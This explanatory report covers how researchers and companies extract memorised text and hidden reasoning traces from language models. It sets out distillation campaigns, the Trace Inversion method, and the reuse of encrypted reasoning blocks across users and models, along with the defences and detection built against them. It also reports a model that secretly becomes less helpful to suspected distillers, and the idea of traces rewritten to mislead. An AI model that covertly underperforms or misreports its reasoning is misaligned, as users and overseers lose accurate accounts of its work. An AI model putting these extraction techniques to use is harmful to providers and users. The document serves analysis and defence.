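The opinion accepts restrictions on a model's outputs as evidence, because they can reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries. But it notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, and that authorities must consider that risk too. A filter alone is therefore unlikely to make a model anonymous, particularly if the developer publishes the weights. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing. The opinion also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. ChatGPT, for example, seemed private only under ordinary prompts.

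### Memorised text in copyright cases

Courts have also considered whether people can extract copyrighted works from models. Ahmed and colleagues summarise two US judgments from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found that training a language model on copyrighted books can, within limits, be fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

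In November 2025, a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society, over song lyrics. It found that both the lyrics a model outputs and the memorised lyrics encoded in its weights can be infringing copies. Under that reasoning, a filter could prevent copies in the output but not those in the weights. OpenAI was appealing when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in January 2026.

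GEMA's case involved simple prompts, and a court might treat text differently if someone had to defeat safeguards to get it. Ahmed and colleagues defeated safeguards to get text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok began to continue *Harry Potter* as soon as the researchers asked.

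## Copying language models that hide their reasoning

A rival can try to copy a language model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies. Extracting the model's last layer or the books it has memorised is much less useful for this purpose. The most valuable part of a reply is often the reasoning trace, which the largest providers now hide.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

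Suppose a small "student" model is learning multiplication from a stronger "teacher". If the student sees only "17 × 23 = 391", it has to learn to produce 391 without intermediate steps, and at first it might succeed 2% of the time. A reasoning trace supplies the steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, and 340 + 51 = 391. If the student gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all three right 73% of the time. It can also use the same method for 18 × 24, where remembering 391 would not help.

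In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared training on a model's answers with training on its full reasoning traces. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on output from DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose traces anyone can read. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama scored 42.1% before this training, 44.0% after training on answers and 59.6% after training on traces. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, Qwen scored 28.3% before this training, 21.6% after training on answers and 43.7% after training on traces.

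The benefit was uneven. Traces raised Qwen's MATH500 score only from 71.2% to 72.2% and lowered Llama's score on programming problems from 13.1% to 9.8%.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a similar comparison that the company ran for cybersecurity skills. One group of student models learned from what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools. Another group also learned from the exact reasoning traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests and, after further training, kept an advantage when they had more computing time to answer.

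### From open reasoning to encrypted blocks

Providers haven't always treated distillation as a threat. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that in October 2024, OpenAI was giving developers instructions for distilling its leading models through its API. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which behaved much like OpenAI's o1. Developers then distilled R1 into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* says that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models. But o1 already hid its raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected it from ordinary replies.

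Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now withhold the full trace, though customers may get a summary instead. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was about 592 tokens long, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden trace. They could work out the trace's length because OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and reports how many the model used.

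A provider that hides the trace still needs a way to make it available to the model in later requests. A model that books a trip, for example, may search for flights, wait for the results and then continue, and it does this better if it can consult its earlier reasoning. The provider can store the trace on its own servers, or encrypt it and send it to the customer's program, which can't read it but returns it with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that encrypting and sending the trace saves the provider from storing it.

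### The campaigns that American companies allege

In February 2026, Google reported that one campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests to try to clone it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, Computer Weekly reported.

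The most detailed allegations that month came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, politically "safe" replies |
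| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says that in the smallest campaign, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible trace for training but doesn't reveal the original. Anthropic also says that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

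Anthropic says it identified the three firms with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these firms and used the same post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Just Security regarded OpenAI's disclosure to Congress as corroboration, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

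Later claims were larger. Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts, though Techzine points out that this doesn't mean the campaign succeeded. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*: the four above plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

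That month Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. Most of the activity came on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign but that it was not sure a single actor was behind all of it. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

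Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. According to ITPro, China's commerce ministry rejected the American agencies' allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The foreign ministry called on the US to stop "making false accusations". China also threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi's weights are public, so this would not have required fraudulent accounts.

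Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. It says that a company that lacks a training process for some ability can improve quickly by copying the leading model, but that most distillation is fairly benign work such as cleaning and refining existing data. Counts of accounts and tokens can't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy, because that would take evidence of what the models would have been like without it.

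### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

The technique that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek has the target model invent the missing reasoning, so a provider can counter it by training the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this defense by training a separate model, called an inverter, that runs on the attacker's own computers and writes the reasoning instead. Their method, Trace Inversion, has three stages.

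In the first stage, the attacker gives 10,000 public questions to a model whose traces are visible and asks another model to summarise each trace. The inverter then learns to work backwards. It receives a question x, an answer y and a summary b, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

−log p(t | x, y, b)

where t is the real trace and p is the probability the inverter gives it. The second stage sends another 10,000 questions to the target and passes its answers and summaries to the inverter, which writes a trace for each. Finally, the attacker trains the student on the questions, the invented traces and the target's answers.

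One of the questions asks for the number k that makes k·a + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). GPT-5.4 mini's summary of its reasoning consists mostly of vague statements that it will take the steps in order. Hiding the trace does not hide the method, however, because the final answer includes the working: the two vectors are (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), so (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4), and k = −1/3. From this the inverter writes a much longer trace, which includes a discussion of what "parallel" means, the setup of the equations and a check on whether a negative result is allowed.

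Zhang and colleagues checked the inverter against R1, whose real traces they could read. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens. When they only asked Qwen to write the missing trace, it produced about 1,000 tokens, but after training on traces from a much weaker model, it produced about 4,970. The overlap in tokens between invented and real traces, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 35 to 53. Two unrelated discussions of the same problem would share many words, so a score of 53 is only modest evidence that the inverter recovers R1's actual reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-5.4 mini. However, an attacker who wants to train a better student does not need an accurate record of the target's reasoning.

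Invented traces sometimes worked better than real ones. Qwen scored 74.1% on MATH500 after training on traces that an R1-trained inverter wrote from R1's answers, and 72.2% after training on the traces R1 produced. Real traces contain mistakes and abandoned attempts. The inverter is given the answer, so it tends to write reasoning that leads directly to it.

### How much came from GPT-5.4 mini

The table shows the results when GPT-5.4 mini was the target. "Weak R1" is a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters.

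| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Invented traces (inverter trained on R1) | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 16.6% |
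| Invented traces (inverter trained on weak R1) | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Weak R1's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |

Training on invented traces raised Llama's score on MATH500 from 42.1% to 52.4%, a gain of about 10 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 36-point gap between 52.4% and the 16.4% that Llama scored when it trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. Most of that gap arises because training on the answers and summaries lowered Llama's score.

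An attacker who could use R1 to train the inverter could also have trained Llama directly on R1's traces, which would have raised Llama's score to 59.6% without querying OpenAI. Qwen scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500 when trained on the invented traces than when trained on R1's, and no higher on JEEBench. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these tests, so an attacker who already had R1 had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini.

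The weak R1 is a fairer stand-in for an attacker whose own models are far behind the target. Training Qwen directly on the weak model's traces made it worse. Zhang and colleagues then used those traces only to train the inverter, gave the inverter GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and trained Qwen on its output. Qwen scored 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench than when trained on the weak model's own traces. Compared with no extra training, though, it gained only two points on MATH500 and three on JEEBench. Llama gained six points on MATH500 and almost nothing on JEEBench.

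The target also can't be credited with all of the 10 or 12 points. The inverter is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so the traces came from a larger model as well as from better answers. The researchers could separate these effects by giving the same inverter the weak model's answers and comparing the students, but their main experiments do not include this test. The figures also vary between runs or settings. Llama's 52.4% appears elsewhere in the same work as 50.2% for what seems to be the same experiment, so differences of two or three points mean little.

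Removing the summaries protected the target somewhat. It lowered the students' scores by two to five points, and Llama's JEEBench score fell back to its starting level. But Qwen still gained 13 points on JEEBench from answers alone.

Qwen's score on MATH500 rose with more queries, from 67.0% with 5,000, which was below its starting point, to 80.8% with 15,000. GPT-5.4 mini itself scores 91.4%. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.28, so 15,000 would cost about $260, excluding the attacker's own computing. These experiments show that useful training doesn't require the hidden trace, and that the queries cost too little to deter an attacker. They don't show whether a company could use invented traces to bring a large model close to the best commercial ones.

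### Encrypted blocks that opened in the wrong place

Trace Inversion produces a substitute for the hidden reasoning. In 2026, researchers also found that a flaw in how providers handled encrypted blocks let them obtain the reasoning itself.

Encryption stops a customer from reading the block directly, but the provider's servers must decrypt it so that the model can continue its work. The servers therefore need to check who is returning the block, in which conversation, and to which model. Suppose Alice's travel assistant receives a block from one model in one conversation. If the server will also decrypt it for Bob, in another conversation or with a less carefully protected model, then whoever holds the block can try different users, conversations and models to find where its contents are easiest to extract.

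*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August 2026, reported flaws of this kind at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers tested the services in early July and recovered the hidden reasoning of frontier models in plain text. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem, according to weijinresearch.

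Besides the providers' trade secrets, a trace can reveal what a user wrote, such as a medical history, and dangerous details that the model left out of its answer. Developers may have kept encrypted blocks in logs or shared them with colleagues because the blocks looked unreadable. OpenAI confirmed that before one of its fixes, someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents. It also said that nobody had broken its encryption, entered a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

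After the three providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. OpenAI said it had strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and model families, and added checks that withhold output that appears to expose reasoning. It also said that it still needed more checks against attacks through tool output, and that versions of its models run by partner companies needed the same protection as those it runs itself.

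A standard cryptographic technique would prevent this kind of reuse. When the server encrypts a trace, it can include the user, conversation and model in the calculation, so that decryption fails if any of them differs when the encrypted trace comes back. The drawback is that an application can no longer switch models halfway through a task and keep the earlier reasoning.

With the block bound this way, the original user can still ask the original model to repeat its reasoning in the same conversation. To prevent this, the provider has to withhold the reply or train the model to refuse.

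### Traces written to mislead a student

A provider could publish reasoning traces that are bad training material instead of hiding the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods for producing such traces, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, which keep the answer correct but make the reasoning hard for another model to imitate.

Antidistillation sampling changes how the model picks each token. The provider estimates how much learning from each possible token would harm a stand-in student, and adds that estimate, h, to the token's usual score:

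adjusted score = log p + λ·h

Here p is the token's ordinary probability and λ controls the strength of the defence. Suppose the model chooses between two continuations with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the less likely one would harm a student, with h = 1. With λ = 1, the probability of the harmful continuation rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Over thousands of tokens, these changes make the trace less useful to learn from. Prediction Poisoning applied the same idea to the confidence scores of classifiers.

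Antidistillation sampling has the same weakness, because attackers can discard the reasoning trace and keep the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that their inverter never sees the published reasoning, so misleading reasoning doesn't affect it. Attackers may also notice that the reasoning has been poisoned. The American agencies say the campaigns they investigated used "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures.

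Hiding or rewriting a model's reasoning harms honest users in a way that attackers can avoid. A programmer trying to learn why an AI agent deleted the wrong folder may get a summary that omits the mistaken assumption, or a rewritten trace that gives a different reason. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what autonomous systems are doing, because a trace often shows the first sign that a process is going wrong. He concedes that traces aren't always reliable. Still, a trace altered to mislead a rival would be worse for monitoring these systems than an honest statement that the reasoning is unavailable.

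The agencies recommend altering only the replies to suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. Whether the provider does this openly matters to anyone flagged by mistake. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), says that users can see when its safeguards against distillation are active, although Techzine writes that the model "secretly" conceals how it reaches its answers and becomes deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. A separate safeguard, which users can't see, makes Fable 5 less effective for certain work on competing AI models by changing the prompt or the model's internal behaviour. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and the customers affected would have no way of knowing why their answers were worse.

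### Finding a campaign spread over thousands of accounts

Model owners have tried to detect extraction from clients' queries since well before chatbots. PRADA, a detector proposed for image classifiers in 2018, measured how far each new picture from a client was from that client's earlier ones. These distances roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary clients, but not for attackers who made new pictures by altering old ones. PRADA raised an alarm when a client's distances departed too far from the curve.

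A detector of this kind needs many queries from one client. In the campaign OpenAI described, 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users, or about four each. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The resellers that provide this access, known as "transfer stations", also mix distillation requests with those of other customers. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

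Providers therefore look for similarities between accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and send requests at coordinated times are much stronger evidence of a campaign. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect these patterns and requests that try to draw out reasoning. It also says it has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that attackers often exploited, and begun to share its findings with other companies.

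This kind of detection usually comes after the copier has collected some of the data. It also misses conversations that legitimate customers have and then sell. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of such conversations, which makes distillation hard to stop altogether. These logs would contain only what the customer saw, so hiding the reasoning trace limits their value even when the provider doesn't know about the sale.

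### Anthropic's reported fall of 90 to 99%

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new measures had reduced the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, and called this "early evidence". KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures, which fall into three groups.

- **Limits on moving traces.** With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation. Older models with weaker protection cannot read traces from the newer ones. For Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.
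- **Classifiers.** Two classifiers look for requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic says that internal and external teams tested them and that it corrected the weaknesses they found.
- **Bans and charges.** Anthropic links signals from different accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive.

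Limiting each trace to particular conversations, models and organisations addresses the flaw in encrypted blocks most directly. These limits don't depend on recognising a suspicious sentence, so an attacker can't get around them just by rewording a request.

Anthropic reports that its classifiers mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Because extraction attempts are probably rare too, legitimate requests could still make up a large share of those blocked. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts and the classifiers catch 95% of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would block 950 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The real proportion could be much lower or higher, depending on how common extraction attempts are and how far the error rate is below 0.1%. Clubic's *Anthropic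 pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that customers may have to pay for some of these mistakes. Several developers also had to change their software to work with the new limits.

The headline figure is narrower than it looks. Anthropic's statement that distillers harvest 90 to 99% less "data" rests on a count of reasoning tokens, which it says is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported from Reuters. The count leaves out several things:

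- final answers, which are all that Trace Inversion needs;
- copying from other providers, or from logs bought from their customers;
- extraction that Anthropic failed to notice, which might have grown as the obvious attempts declined;
- how good the resulting copies are.

Someone who used to extract a billion reasoning tokens a month would still get between 10 million and 100 million after the fall. At about 2,500 tokens per trace, roughly the length implied by GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, that is 4,000 to 40,000 traces a month. This would be enough for an experiment like the one by Zhang and colleagues, but far less than a company would want for a large model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers aim for millions of responses. The reduction could therefore greatly hinder the largest campaigns while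 barely affecting a small laboratory. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much computing power is available to train it.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and its willingness to lose that money is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But the figures come from its own measurements, not an independent audit, and it acknowledges not knowing how long its defences will hold against new techniques. In the post, Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

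### OpenAI's tests in November

On 20 November, OpenAI published results from attacking its own models with automated programs that adapted to the defences. It reported how often the programs recovered hidden reasoning, rather than counting what distillers took.

| Reasoning the attack sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
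| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These tests measure the defence more directly than Anthropic's count does, because they don't depend on how active real distillers are or on whether OpenAI notices them. They also show how weak the earlier protection was. At the first rate in the table, an attacker who wanted 10,000 traces would have needed about 18,500 attempts against GPT-6 Astra. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, the easier of the two routes would take about 1.1 million, or 60 times as many. That would give OpenAI far more chances to notice the campaign and ban the accounts. OpenAI says it already takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week.

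The comparison changes both the model and its safeguards, so it doesn't show which caused the improvement. OpenAI also chose the attacking programs, and many defences have passed their designers' own adaptive tests and then failed against outsiders. This is a reason for caution about the 0.2%, even if the improvement is large.

Some of the new protection makes things harder for developers who edit conversations. The API now ties hidden reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a user or a program changes an earlier message, O'Shei explains, the API drops all the reasoning that followed. This prevents an attacker from giving a model its old reasoning under new instructions. But a legitimate application that shortens a long conversation or corrects a typo in an early message may also lose the reasoning, and its developer may have to pay for the model to work through the problem again.
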